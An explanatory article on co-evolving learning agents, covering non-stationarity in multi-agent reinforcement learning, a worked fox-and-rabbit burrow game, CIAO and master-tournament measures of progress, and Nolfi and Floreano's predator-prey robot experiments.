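# Co-evolving learning agents: what can be guaranteed when each learner is part of the others' environment

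## What changes when other learners are part of the environment

In co-evolution, two or more populations or agents adapt to each other, so the success of each depends on the current state of the others. The term comes from biology, where faster foxes favour faster rabbits and vice versa. Computer scientists adopted the process to produce good programs without first defining what a good program is. They let candidates compete, keep the winners and rely on the competition getting harder. Co-evolution also occurs, whether planned or not, wherever several programs learn in a shared environment.

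Some co-evolving learners can be measured by a standard outside the competition. *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi's (2007) doctoral thesis on artificial evolution, discusses a well-known experiment in which Hillis co-evolved sorting networks (fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order) and got better networks than an ordinary evolutionary search gave him. Anyone can check how well a network sorts. But how well a program chases another program depends on the program it is chasing, and much of the difficulty in giving guarantees comes from this lack of an outside standard.

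### One learner in a fixed world

In reinforcement learning, an agent is the part of a system that observes, acts and learns. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes and remembers. Its reward is a number it receives after each action, which the designer intends to represent success. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the usual model of the agent's environment, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. The name refers to the Markov property, which means that once the current state is known, earlier history gives no further information about what comes next.

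An environment is stationary if the same action in the same situation always gives the same probabilities of outcomes and rewards. The outcomes can still be unpredictable, as they are when rolling a fair die. Swapping that die for a loaded one partway through a game would make the environment non-stationary, because the probabilities would change.

Q-learning is the standard example of a method with a guarantee for this setting. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry is its estimate of the total future reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less by a factor γ per step. After each action the agent sees a reward r and a next state s′, and moves one entry part of the way towards what it has just seen:

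$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\,\big]$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the true values with probability 1, and an agent that then picks the highest entry in every state follows an optimal policy. Even this guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited experience, and it requires that rewards be bounded and that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number. Rates that shrink like 1/n, where n is the number of tries, meet this condition.

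The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities and average rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on when the action is taken. The proof shows why this matters. Watkins and Dayan treat each past experience as a card in a growing deck, and imagine an artificial world that replays cards from the deck. At every stage, the Q table is exactly right for the artificial world. As the deck grows, the artificial world comes to resemble the real one, because averages over past episodes approach the real probabilities. If the real probabilities change along the way, the deck holds cards from two different worlds, and its average need not describe either of them.

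### The environment that one agent faces

With a second agent in the world, the next state depends on both agents' actions. The usual model is a Markov game: one set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i), where a_i is the action of agent i and a_−i stands for the actions of everyone else. Agent i controls only its own action. What it meets is an average over what the others do:

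$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here π_−i is the policy of the others, and the reward is averaged in the same way. If π_−i is fixed, agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states this as a proposition and notes that any single-agent method is then sound. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes how practitioners use this in training: they freeze the opponents, treat their behaviour as part of the environment and solve the resulting single-agent problem.

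The formula also shows where the failure occurs. P on the right-hand side gives the rules of the joint world and never changes, but π_−i changes whenever another agent learns, and P_i on the left changes with it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call what agent i faces its "perspective environment". They point out that the agent's expected return can change even when the objective world and its own policy stay the same, and conclude that the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent methods therefore no longer hold.

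The averaging also assumes that the others act on the current state alone. If they act on remembered history, the current state may not be enough for agent i to predict what comes next, so the Markov property can fail as well. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* gives formal conditions under which concurrent learning breaks the Markov property for a learner that does not communicate with the others.

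### The fox and the rabbit

A rabbit hides each night in the left burrow with probability 0.8 and in the right burrow otherwise. A fox searches one burrow each night. The fox earns 1 if it finds the rabbit and 0 otherwise, and the rabbit earns 1 if it isn't found and 0 otherwise. There is a single state and each night is independent of the others, so only the average reward matters. The fox learns a value of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, and goes left.

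Then the rabbit starts hiding on the left with probability 0.3. The true values become 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, so the fox's learned choice is now the worse one, even though the burrows and payoffs have not changed.

If the fox has tried each burrow 1,000 times and keeps plain averages, it recovers slowly. It needs, on average, another 1,500 tries of each burrow before the two estimates meet at 0.5, which is longer than it originally spent learning. If it always goes to the burrow with the higher estimate, it may never recover. Its estimate for left falls towards 0.3 but stays above the outdated 0.2 for right, so it keeps going left. A constant learning rate of 0.1 closes the gap in about nine tries of each burrow. But the squares of a constant learning rate do not add up to a finite number, so the theorem does not apply, and the fox's estimates keep fluctuating by roughly 0.1 either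 way however long the rabbit holds still.

The fox's behaviour gave the rabbit a reason to shift. Against a fox that always searches left, a rabbit that hides there with probability 0.8 earns 0.2 a night and could earn 1 by moving right for good. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls this kind of change, which an agent's own policy causes through the responses of others, endogenous non-stationarity. It argues that the harder an agent exploits a regularity, the stronger the incentive for others to remove it. In the burrow example, if the fox searched left on only 60 per cent of nights, the rabbit would earn 0.44 where it stood and 0.6 at best, so it would gain only 0.16 by moving, compared with 0.8 when the fox always searches left. How fast real opponents act on such incentives is an empirical question.

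The fox's world can be treated as stationary if the state includes the rabbit's memory and learning rule. Similarly, *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes learners with fixed update rules as moving through a Markov chain of joint policies, whose transition rule does not change. But the fox cannot observe the rabbit's internal state, so it must act on partial information, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* observes. Q-learning's convergence theorem also requires every state to recur infinitely often, and a rabbit that keeps learning may never be in the same internal state twice.

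A learner that ignores the others' learning does not necessarily do badly. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, reports that agents which treat the others as part of a fixed environment sometimes perform satisfactorily in practice, even though they have no guarantee of converging outside special settings.

### Best responses, cycles and the Red Queen

A best response is a policy that earns the most against the others' given policies. Against the shifted rabbit, the fox's best response is to search right every night. The rabbit's best response to that is to hide on the left every night, so the fox switches back to searching left, and the cycle continues without end. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same cycle in rock-paper-scissors, where each player learns to beat the other's favourite move,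 which gives the other a reason to change it.

Contests are intransitive when A beats B and B beats C but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Miconi describes a version for two species, which the burrows fit exactly. Four successive improvements lead back to the start: the left-searching fox beats the left-hiding rabbit, the right-hiding rabbit beats that fox, the right-searching fox beats that rabbit, and the left-hiding rabbit beats the right-searching fox.

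The cycle has a resting point at the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Here, both animals choose left and right with probability 0.5 each, and each earns 0.5 on average. If the rabbit uses any other probabilities, the fox's best response earns more than 0.5. The game is also constant-sum, meaning that the players' rewards always add up to the same amount, in this case 1. If that amount is zero, the game is called zero-sum. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, their scores cannot both rise, even when both players are improving.

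Biologists call that last situation the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in place. Each side's improvement is offset by the other's, so scores can stay flat or fall while both sides improve. Miconi traces the idea to Van Valen, who proposed that each species' environment keeps deteriorating because other species keep adapting, and quotes Dawkins and Krebs on the progress this may hide. It may be that modern predators catch modern prey no more often than Eocene predators caught Eocene prey, but would massacre Eocene prey if they could meet them. This is only a possibility, because a flat score is equally consistent with an arms race and with the two animals going round in circles between the burrows.

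### Local, historical and global progress

To tell an arms race from a circle, one has to say what "better" means. Beating someone is not enough. Miconi imagines an individual A that defeats every opponent except Z, while Z loses to everyone except A. Z wins their match, and hardly anyone would call it the better player. His remedy is to compare two individuals by their results against a common set of opponents, under a stated criterion such as the average score. Three choices of that set give three kinds of progress:

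- Local progress: new individuals do better than their ancestors did against current opponents.
- Historical progress: they do better against all the opponents met so far.
- Global progress: they do better against all possible opponents.

The fox can make one of these kinds of progress without the others. When it switches from left to right after the rabbit's shift, it makes local progress, from 0.3 to 0.7. Its average against the two rabbits it has met so far falls from 0.55 to 0.45, so it has regressed historically. Both policies average 0.5 against all possible rabbits, with every bias equally likely, so it has made no global progress. These comparisons depend on the criterion as much as on the set of opponents. No fox is globally better than any other by average score, but the fox that searches each burrow half the time has the best worst case, since no rabbit can hold it below 0.5.

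Natural selection and most learning directly produce only local progress. An archive, which stores past opponents so that new agents can be tested against them, can turn this into historical progress. Miconi doubts that any device could enforce global progress as mechanically, because it would need knowledge of opponents that nobody has met. However, he reports Ficici's result that historical progress implies global progress if the criterion is Nash equilibrium and the algorithm never discards anything. The implication fails for average score, the criterion most researchers have in mind, even with a perfect memory.

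### What a guarantee might promise

Q-learning's guarantee covers nearly everything one could want when there is one learner in a fixed world, but with several learners it splits into at least four separate guarantees. In the following example, the rabbit hides on the left with probability 0.8 for the first 500 nights and 0.3 for the next 500, and three foxes have different habits. The figures are expected earnings.

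| Fox | Nights 1–500 | Nights 501–1,000 | Regret | Worst average against a new rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 400 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, then right | 400 | 350 | −200 | 0 |
| Half and half | 250 | 250 | 50 | 0.5 |

The simplest guarantee is that an agent's reward rises over time. The success-story algorithm is meant to provide something like this by undoing policy changes that are not followed by a higher average reward. No fox in the table achieves rising reward. Even the one that adapts perfectly drops from 400 to 350, because the new rabbit is harder to exploit. An agent's reward can also rise simply because its opponent got worse, and in a constant-sum game both sides' rewards cannot rise together.

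Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best fixed action in hindsight, assuming the opponents' moves stayed the same. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists a bound on regret as one of the ways to keep a guarantee when convergence is out of reach. The great advantage of such a bound is that it does not require stationarity. But the stubborn fox earned 150 in the second half, when it could have earned 350, and its regret is still zero because no single burrow would have earned more over the whole period. Because regret holds the opponents' moves fixed, it also doesn't account for how the rabbit would have responded if the fox had acted differently.

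Convergence to equilibrium means that the agents' policies approach a point where no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The existence of such a point is not evidence that learning will reach it. A fox that always searches the burrow with the higher value cannot play the equilibrium of this game, which requires it to mix between burrows. The half-and-half fox does play its part of the equilibrium, but it earned less than the stubborn fox over the 1,000 nights. Playing the equilibrium protects the fox against a clever rabbit but doesn't exploit a careless one.

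The remaining guarantee is strength against unseen opponents, which is what people usually mean when they call a program good. In the burrows example, anyone can work out the worst case on paper. When the space of possible opponents is too large to sample, nobody can compute the worst case, and an unbeaten record against past opponents is no substitute. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, warn against inferring general superiority from the history of one evolutionary run, and test their creatures against champions from separate runs. The creatures have not faced these champions before, but the same algorithm produced both, so they may share weaknesses.

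## Simulated pursuers and evaders: measuring progress when both sides change

In the burrow game, it is easy to see that the fox and the rabbit are repeating a cycle. In the mid-1990s Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, at the University of Sussex, built a simulated chase too complicated for that, and much of their work went into finding out whether their simulated animals were improving at all. Miller and Cliff (1994) had already argued that pursuit and evasion deserved simulation because chases are common in nature, require continuous control of a moving body, and often favour what they call protean behaviour, meaning behaviour that is unpredictable because unpredictability is an advantage.

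### The chase and its scoring

Cliff and Miller evolved a population of 100 pursuers alongside a population of 100 evaders. A developmental program turned each individual's genotype, a string of about 1,600 bits, into a simulated body with eyes and a neural network to steer it. The network was recurrent, meaning its units fed back into one another, so its output could depend on past as well as current sensory input. The genotype therefore encoded a policy with memory. The populations learned through selection, in which individuals with better scores left more offspring, whose genotypes differed from their parents' by random changes.

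A trial put one pursuer against one evader for up to 15 simulated seconds. The simulation included noise, so the same pair could get a different result if they met again. Each pursuer and evader faced the best opponent from the previous generation. This takes 200 pairings per generation, whereas pairing every pursuer with every evader would take 10,000. It also makes scores within a population comparable, because all 100 members face the same opponent. However, which members reproduce then depends on the peculiarities of that one opponent.

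The two scores do not add up to a constant. An evader scored higher the longer it lasted. A pursuer earned credit for getting close as well as for making contact, so selection could favor better pursuers even in early generations, when hardly any caught an evader. If a pursuer follows just behind an evader for the full 15 seconds without touching it, both score well. If the pursuer wanders off instead, the evader scores just as well but the pursuer scores badly, so the total is lower. The population averages are even less closely related, because they come from different matches. One is the average score of 100 pursuers chasing a single evader, and the other is the average score of 100 evaders fleeing a single pursuer.

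### Two curves that fit opposite stories

In a run of 700 generations, the pursuers' fitness climbed for about 200 generations and then stalled, while the evaders' fitness fell to about 70 per cent of its starting level. These curves could mean that the pursuers stopped improving and the evaders got worse, as they would for a single population on a fixed task. But each side's fitness here also depends on its opponents, which were changing too, so both sides may instead have kept improving.

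Let F(g, h) be the average score of the best pursuer of generation g against the best evader of generation h. A pursuer of generation g is scored on F(g, g−1), and the change from one generation to the next has two parts:

$$F(g{+}1,g)-F(g,g{-}1)=\big[F(g{+}1,g)-F(g,g)\big]+\big[F(g,g)-F(g,g{-}1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the pursuer's change with the evader held fixed, and the second is the effect of the evader's change with the pursuer held fixed. The fitness curve shows only their sum. If the pursuer's improvement raises its score by 5 points and the evader's improvement lowers it by 5, the curve is as flat as it would be if neither had changed.

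The stall after generation 200 is therefore consistent with an arms race in which each side keeps cancelling the other's gains, but also with two populations that have stopped improving. The evaders' decline is also ambiguous. At the start, pursuers with random networks mostly fail to chase, so an evader can score well without any skill at evading. Its descendants may be far better at escaping and still score lower because the pursuers now chase them.

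The pursuers most likely learned to chase during the first 200 generations. But that conclusion depends on knowing that they started from random networks, because evaders that became steadily easier to catch would have produced the same two curves. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) even call graphs of relative fitness over time "effectively meaningless".

### Replaying the ancestors

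Cliff and Miller's remedy was to stage the contests with ancestors that nature cannot, because a simulation can store its dead. The procedure, which they called "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponent", or CIAO, runs as follows:

1. During the run, save the best individual of each population in every generation.
2. After the run, take the best pursuer of generation g and test it against the best evader of generation g, then g−1, and so on back to the first.
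3. Repeat this for every g, and do the same for the evaders against ancestral pursuers.
4. Draw the results as a grid, with one generation per row and one ancestral opponent per column, and shade each cell by how decisively the current individual won.

For 700 generations, one such grid needs 245,350 pairings, and each pairing may need several trials because the results are noisy. The ordinary fitness curve covers only the cells along the grid's diagonal edge, where opponents from the same generation meet, so all the other cells add new information.

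Suppose the fox and the rabbit in the burrow game take turns switching to a best response. The table shows the grid, with 1 where the fox finds the rabbit and 0 where it doesn't.

| Fox | Rabbit 1 (left) | Rabbit 2 (right) | Rabbit 3 (right) | Rabbit 4 (left) | Rabbit 5 (left) | Rabbit 6 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left) | 1 | | | | | |
| 2 (left) | 1 | 0 | | | | |
| 3 (right) | 0 | 1 | 1 | | | |
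| 4 (right) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |
| 5 (left) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 6 (left) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every fox beats the rabbit from one generation earlier and loses to the rabbit from three generations earlier. The sixth fox beats the rabbit from five generations earlier. Wins and losses therefore lie in stripes parallel to the diagonal, as Cliff and Miller expected of a regular cycle. Under steady progress, each individual would beat its ancestral opponents, and beat the oldest by the widest margin, so the shading would change smoothly away from the diagonal. A lineage that forgets would beat recent opponents but lose to older ones that its ancestors could beat, and unlike in a cycle, the lost ability need not come back.

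Cliff and Miller also compared genotypes. The simplest way is to count the positions at which two strings differ. Two unrelated random strings of 1,600 bits differ at about 800 positions, with a standard deviation of 20. If the best pursuers of generations 300 and 600 differ at only a few dozen positions, the lineage has either changed little or changed and then returned to a similar genotype. Comparing the generations in between shows which happened. If the members of a single population are nearly identical, selection has little variation left to act on.

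However, genetic distance is a poor guide to ability. Many different genetic strings can produce animals that behave alike, and changing a single bit can alter behaviour drastically. Genetic measures can therefore detect change in a lineage, but testing whether it is improving requires contests.

The simulations gave mixed results. In the companion paper of 1996, Cliff and Miller reported that co-evolution had produced good pursuers and evaders from random beginnings, without anyone supplying a strategy. But both were rather specialized to what their opponents were doing at the time. Such specialists can be expected to do well near the diagonal of a CIAO plot, but won't necessarily succeed against earlier opponents. In the terms of the previous section, the results are good evidence of local progress but weak evidence of historical progress.

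The evolved bodies gave clearer results. Pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, while evaders usually evolved eyes that pointed sideways or backwards, much as in cheetahs and gazelles. Cliff and Miller found that it helped to spread the populations out in space, to allow genes to duplicate, and to let the developmental program build symmetrical bodies. Even without a tournament, the eye positions suggest that selection fitted each animal to its role. They do not show whether a pursuer from late in the run would catch an evader from the middle.

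### Tartan patterns

CIAO plots became a standard tool, and researchers used them for robots, Go players and several simpler games. Most of the plots looked little like the ideal drawings. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in the literature, none with regular bands. Eight showed smooth progress, four were nearly uniform and showed no progress, and ten looked like tartan, an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles.

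Blocks appear when a population keeps one strategy for many generations and then abruptly changes it. The burrow table contains small ones. If the fox and the rabbit switched at irregular intervals, the stripes would break up, leaving only the blocks. Some researchers had therefore taken tartan as support for cycling. To test this reading, Cartlidge and Bullock co-evolved players of rock-paper-scissors, a game whose structure they knew completely, in three studies of 256 generations each.

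In the first, a genotype was three numbers that gave the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. Mutations made modest changes, and each of the two populations of 20 could follow the other smoothly. The system cycled about once every 40 generations. Its CIAO plot had diagonal bands, which became clear once the researchers blurred the image and extracted its contours.

The second study used the same game with more complicated players. Each genotype encoded a small machine that chose its next move based on the opponent's last one, and a single mutation could leave its play unchanged or transform it. The populations, now of 25, still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot showed a tartan pattern. Whenever the best player in one population switched to rock, the best player in the other switched to paper, but two of the eight switches to paper were not prompted by a switch to rock.

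In the third study, Cartlidge and Bullock kept the machines and mutations of the second but removed selection, so every individual had the same chance of reproducing regardless of how well it played. Neither population was adapting to anything, and one population's behaviour did not help predict the other's, but the plot again had a tartan pattern.

A tartan plot can therefore come from two populations pursuing each other or from two populations wandering at random, and a researcher cannot safely tell which by looking at the plot alone. After processing the images, Cartlidge and Bullock saw a diagonal band near the edge of the second study's plot but not the third's, though they could not rule out that the band was an artefact of the edge. They described one representative run for each study and did not measure the differences between the plots, so a suitable statistic might still separate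 the two cases.

They solved this by looking at the strategies directly. They marked each generation in which the best player of one population mostly played paper, or the best of the other mostly played rock, and checked whether these events followed each other in a repeating order. This worked because they knew in advance which events mattered. Nobody has an equivalent of "mostly plays rock" for a recurrent network that steers a body through a chase. Cliff and Miller's genotypes acted through a whole developmental program, so they seem closer to the machines of the second study than to the three numbers of the first. Any cycles would therefore more likely be irregular.

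Smooth shading can mislead as well. Cartlidge and Bullock recount an example from the biologists Dawkins and Krebs, in which predators grow to swallow prey and prey grow to avoid being swallowed. Large bodies also have disadvantages, and eventually one side can't keep growing. Selection then favours a rapid return to small bodies on that side, and the race may start again. A plot that covered only the growing phase would look like steady progress, even though the run was partway through a cycle.

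The plots can still be useful. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, applied them to a simulation of *E. coli* and got results that agreed with observations of real bacteria. He concludes that researchers need other visualisations alongside them.

### Comparing whole populations

A CIAO plot also represents each generation by a single individual, its best. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, object that "best" has several reasonable definitions and that the choice among them can change the result. The best individual may also be a poor guide to the other 99. If one skilled pursuer appears in a population that has otherwise lost the ability to chase, the plot records only the skilled one. They argue that tests of this kind are therefore not sufficient to detect the common ways co-evolution fails.

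Their alternative fills each cell of the grid with the average result of all members of one population against all members of the other. They then compare how the newest and oldest populations in memory do against each opposing population in memory, and average the differences. A positive value means that the newest population does better on average. Because the measure ignores that side's intermediate populations, brief fluctuations do not affect it. Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament had instead averaged each generation's results, which tends to hide cycles.

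The difficulty is that a run of Cliff and Miller's size would need about 630,000 evaluations for a full table of best individuals and 4.9 billion for a full table of whole populations, according to Bader-Natal and Pollack's formulas. Storing only every tenth generation reduces the larger figure to 49 million. Keeping only a sliding window of recent generations also reduces the number of evaluations.

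Bader-Natal and Pollack tried the measure on very simple games, mostly ones in which each individual is a point on a grid and its quality is known independently. The measure produced distinguishable profiles for an arms race, cycling and disengagement, in which one side outclasses the other so thoroughly that the scores no longer separate good individuals from bad. They also show that the window size can change the result drastically. If a game repeats every 40 generations, a window of 40 would compare a population with its near-duplicate and show no change, while a window of 20 would show large swings. Researchers therefore need some idea of the cycle's length to choose a good window, but that length is part of what they want to find out. Like the CIAO plot, the measure covers only opponents that the run produced.

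### What a learner can infer from its own reward

Cliff and Miller could examine their runs from outside, with every ancestor stored. A learner inside the system usually has only its rewards, which are the cells along the diagonal. In the burrow table, the fox receives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. It also knows where it searched, and with only two burrows it can work out where the rabbit was each time. A pursuer that scores badly in a 15-second chase can't reconstruct the evader's policy from its score and its own moves.

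A learner can still compare two of its own policies against the same opponent, which is all that selection within a generation requires. Each of the 100 pursuers faced the same evader, so their ranking was meaningful, apart from noise, even though the fitness curve was not. This comparison isolates the first bracket of the equation above, but it fails when the populations disengage. In generation 48 of Cartlidge and Bullock's second study, every member of one population played scissors and every member of the other played rock. All the scissors players lost alike, so selection had no differences in score to act on until a mutant played something else.

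Rewards from different dates are a much weaker basis for inference. A flat or rising reward is as ambiguous to the learner as the fitness curves were to Cliff and Miller. More data of the same kind won't resolve the ambiguity, because every reward reflects changes in both learners.

A learner that stores its own old policies can do somewhat better, because it can test them against the present opponent, though it cannot bring back an old opponent. In generation 4 of the burrow table, the fox searches right and misses the rabbit, while the fox of generation 1 would have caught it. If an old policy reliably does better than the current one against today's opponent, the learner has given up something it now needs. The opposite result is less informative, because a current policy that does better than all its predecessors against today's opponent may still lose to an opponent that those predecessors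 could beat. Unless the opponent stops learning during the test, the old and new policies also do not face quite the same opponent.

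## Predator and prey robots that rediscover the same strategies

To find out whether two populations keep returning to the same strategies, an observer must be able to tell one strategy from another. That was hard with Cliff and Miller's simulated animals, whose bodies evolved along with their networks. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) gave each species a fixed body and a very small network, so they could describe the strategies by watching the robots. They used the Khepera, a miniature two-wheeled robot.

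### A slow predator with a camera and a fast prey without one

The predator had a camera with a 36-degree field of view and a top speed of 80 mm per second. The prey had no camera but could go twice as fast. Each had eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back, with a range of 3 to 4 cm. They met in a square arena, 47 cm on each side, with high white walls. The prey carried a black stick, which the predator could see from anywhere in the arena if it faced the prey.

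Each network had two output units, one per wheel, which set the wheel speeds every tenth of a second. The sensors fed directly into these units, which also fed back into themselves and each other. Only the connection strengths and thresholds could evolve, and a genotype listed them as 32 numbers for a predator and 22 for a prey.

A contest ended when the predator touched the prey or after 500 updates of the wheel speeds. The predator scored 1 for a catch and 0 otherwise, and the prey scored the reverse. Every contest was therefore constant-sum, unlike Cliff and Miller's, and a predator earned nothing for getting close. Each of the 100 predators and 100 prey met ten opponents, the best from each of the ten previous generations, so selection depended less on the quirks of any one opponent. The best 20 in each population then produced five offspring each, with random changes to about 2 per cent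 of the bits. Nolfi and Floreano continued this for 100 generations and repeated the run ten times from different random genotypes.

*Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots* (Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, 1999) describes a simulation that used sensor readings from real robots. The researchers placed a real Khepera robot at 20 distances from a wall, turned it through a full circle in 2-degree steps, and recorded its sensor readings in a table. They made a similar table with a second robot in place of the wall, and the simulator looked up the readings it needed in these tables.

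### Every champion against every champion

A CIAO plot tests each generation's best individual only against its opponents' ancestors. The master tournament tests it against the best opponent of every generation, including later ones. Floreano and Nolfi had introduced the tournament a year earlier in *God Save the Red Queen! Competition in Co-Evolutionary Robotics*. For 100 generations, the tournament takes 10,000 contests, and each individual's score is the number of opponents it beats out of 100.

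If every new predator could catch all earlier prey and every new prey could escape all earlier predators, the best predator of generation 30 would beat about 30 of the 100 prey, and the best of generation 90 would beat about 90. The prey's scores would climb in the same way. Both curves can rise together, even though each contest has only one winner, because every generation faces the same hundred opponents. The master tournament therefore avoids the main defect of the ordinary fitness curve.

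In the actual runs, the scores averaged over ten replications did not rise. In individual replications, both species improved for periods, but sudden drops followed. The average alone is weak evidence, because rises and drops at different times in different runs cancel out. The full grid for the best replication is more informative. In an arms race, predators would mostly beat prey from earlier generations and mostly lose to prey from later ones, but Nolfi and Floreano found no significant difference between the two halves of the grid.

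### The four-step cycle

Nolfi and Floreano watched the best robots of successive generations and saw the same few kinds of behaviour recur in all ten replications. They sorted these behaviours into two classes for each species.

| Strategy | Behaviour | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (predator) | Tracks the prey and drives towards it | B1 | B2 |
| A2 (predator) | Tracks the prey but stays in one area, and attacks only when the prey is well placed | B2 | B1 |
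| B1 (prey) | Stays still or close to a wall, and tries to escape when its sensors detect the predator | A2 | A1 |
| B2 (prey) | Moves fast around the arena, avoiding walls and the predator | A1 | A2 |

The robots' bodies explain each of these results:

1. A1 beats B1 because a chasing predator can reach a prey that hardly moves. The prey's sensors leave gaps towards the rear on both sides, so it may not detect the attack in time.
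2. B2 beats A1 because the prey is twice as fast as the predator and can simply outrun it.
3. A2 beats B2 because a fast prey sooner or later runs into a predator that waits for it. Another Khepera reflects much less infrared light than a white wall, and Floreano and colleagues give a detection distance of only about 1 cm. At full speed the simulated prey covers 1.6 cm between two updates of its wheel speeds.
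4. B1 beats A2 because neither robot approaches the other. Time runs out, and that counts as a win for the prey.

After the fourth step, the predators do best to return to A1, and the cycle can start again. The cycle has the same structure as the game of the fox and the rabbit, except that nobody designed it. But the scoring rule contributes to it. If a contest that ran out of time counted as a draw, B1 would gain less against A2. Cliff and Miller's scoring rule, which gave predators credit for getting close, would have made waiting less attractive to the predator.

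Nolfi and Floreano date the strategy changes in the best replication. The prey adopted B2 in generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and returned to it in generations 58 and 98. The predators adopted A2 in generation 10, dropped it for A1 after 28 generations, and returned to it in generation 57. The strategies recurred, but the dates only partly fit the four-step order. The prey gave up B2 at about generation 36, while the predators were playing A2, and the predators changed to A1 about two generations later, as the scheme predicts. But when the prey first adopted B2, the predators had already been playing A2, its natural counter, for 11 generations. The predators also returned to A2 one generation before the prey returned to B2, when they should have returned after.

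Nolfi and Floreano acknowledge that the scheme is a simplification. Each class contains many variants, one strategy beats another only with some probability, a population usually contains several strategies at once, and some strategies are easier to find than others. When they plotted the best robots by average speed and average distance from the opponent, the prey formed two distinct groups, but the predators formed a continuum between A1 and A2.

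The real robots behaved similarly, but the evidence is thinner. Floreano and colleagues evolved 20 predators and 20 prey for only 25 generations, which took about 40 hours and covered roughly one swing in the scores. In generation 13, a fast prey met a predator that attacked only from a certain distance. By generation 20, the prey was spinning on the spot and dodging, while the predator circled back after each miss until it hit the prey on a side without sensors. Two generations later, the prey was speeding along the walls again. The predator had not needed to avoid walls for a few generations, so it had lost that ability and crashed into them.

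### Why a compromise did not last

The prey also found a strategy that might have ended the cycle. It moved in circles, as in B1, and ran as soon as it detected the predator, as in B2. This works in principle against both kinds of predator, but the prey sometimes noticed the predator too late, and the strategy disappeared. In *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano suggest that it also disappeared because it may do worse against each kind of predator than the pure strategy suited to that predator.

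Suppose, for illustration, that B2 escapes A1 with probability 0.9 and A2 with probability 0.3, that B1 escapes A1 with probability 0.3 and A2 with probability 0.9, and that the compromise escapes either with probability 0.7. Averaged over both kinds of predator, the compromise is best, at 0.7 against 0.6 for B1 and B2. But when all ten test opponents play A1, B2 scores 0.9 and its descendants take over, and the same happens with B1 when all ten play A2. The compromise scores highest only if four, five or six of the ten opponents play A1, and a population that mostly settles on one strategy at a time will seldom provide such a mixture. Selection can therefore remove the most general strategy even though every robot's score is accurate.

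### Testing against all past champions

The natural remedy is to deliberately test each robot against a mixture of opponents. Rosin and Belew had proposed a "hall of fame", an archive of the best individual from every generation, to supply test opponents. Nolfi and Floreano tried this approach by drawing each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations instead of using the latest ten.

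The master tournament scores now rose steadily and ended close to the maximum. The robots used the same classes of strategy as before, but they kept and refined them. However, the master tournament favors this method because it measures success against the champions of the robots' own run, and the hall of fame had selected the robots for success against many of those champions.

Nolfi and Floreano therefore also matched the best robots from the ten hall-of-fame runs against the best from the ten ordinary runs. The hall-of-fame robots tended to do better, but the results varied a lot between replications. The advantage was also smaller than the master tournaments had suggested.

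When they later gave the prey a camera, the comparison gave a different result. The hall of fame again raised master tournament scores, and raised them more than ordinary co-evolution did. But the robots from ordinary co-evolution tended to win direct contests. Miconi and Channon cite this as evidence that historical progress need not bring global progress.

One explanation is that the archive weakens co-evolution as it grows. In generation 20, on average five of the ten randomly drawn opponents come from the latest ten generations. In generation 100 only one does, so a new strategy in the current opponent has little effect on which robots reproduce. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, add that an archive tends to contain only a few really different kinds of opponent, and that robots can become overfitted to them. In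 the 1998 results, the hall of fame helped in the set-up that cycled most and failed to help where ordinary co-evolution was already making progress, so they do not show that it makes robots worse in general.

### Better sensors and richer surroundings

The prey's camera had a 240-degree field of view. Nolfi and Floreano had suspected that prey without a camera noticed the predator too late to improve beyond a certain point, and could then respond to a better predator only by changing strategy. Prey that see the predator coming can instead refine their existing strategy. With ordinary co-evolution and no archive, the average master tournament scores of both species did rise over the generations, though the prey usually won.

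The result supports their explanation, but it also shows how much the outcome depends on details of the robots, since the selection procedure and population sizes were the same as in the runs that cycled. Anyone who had tested only one of the two kinds of prey would have drawn a different conclusion about co-evolution.

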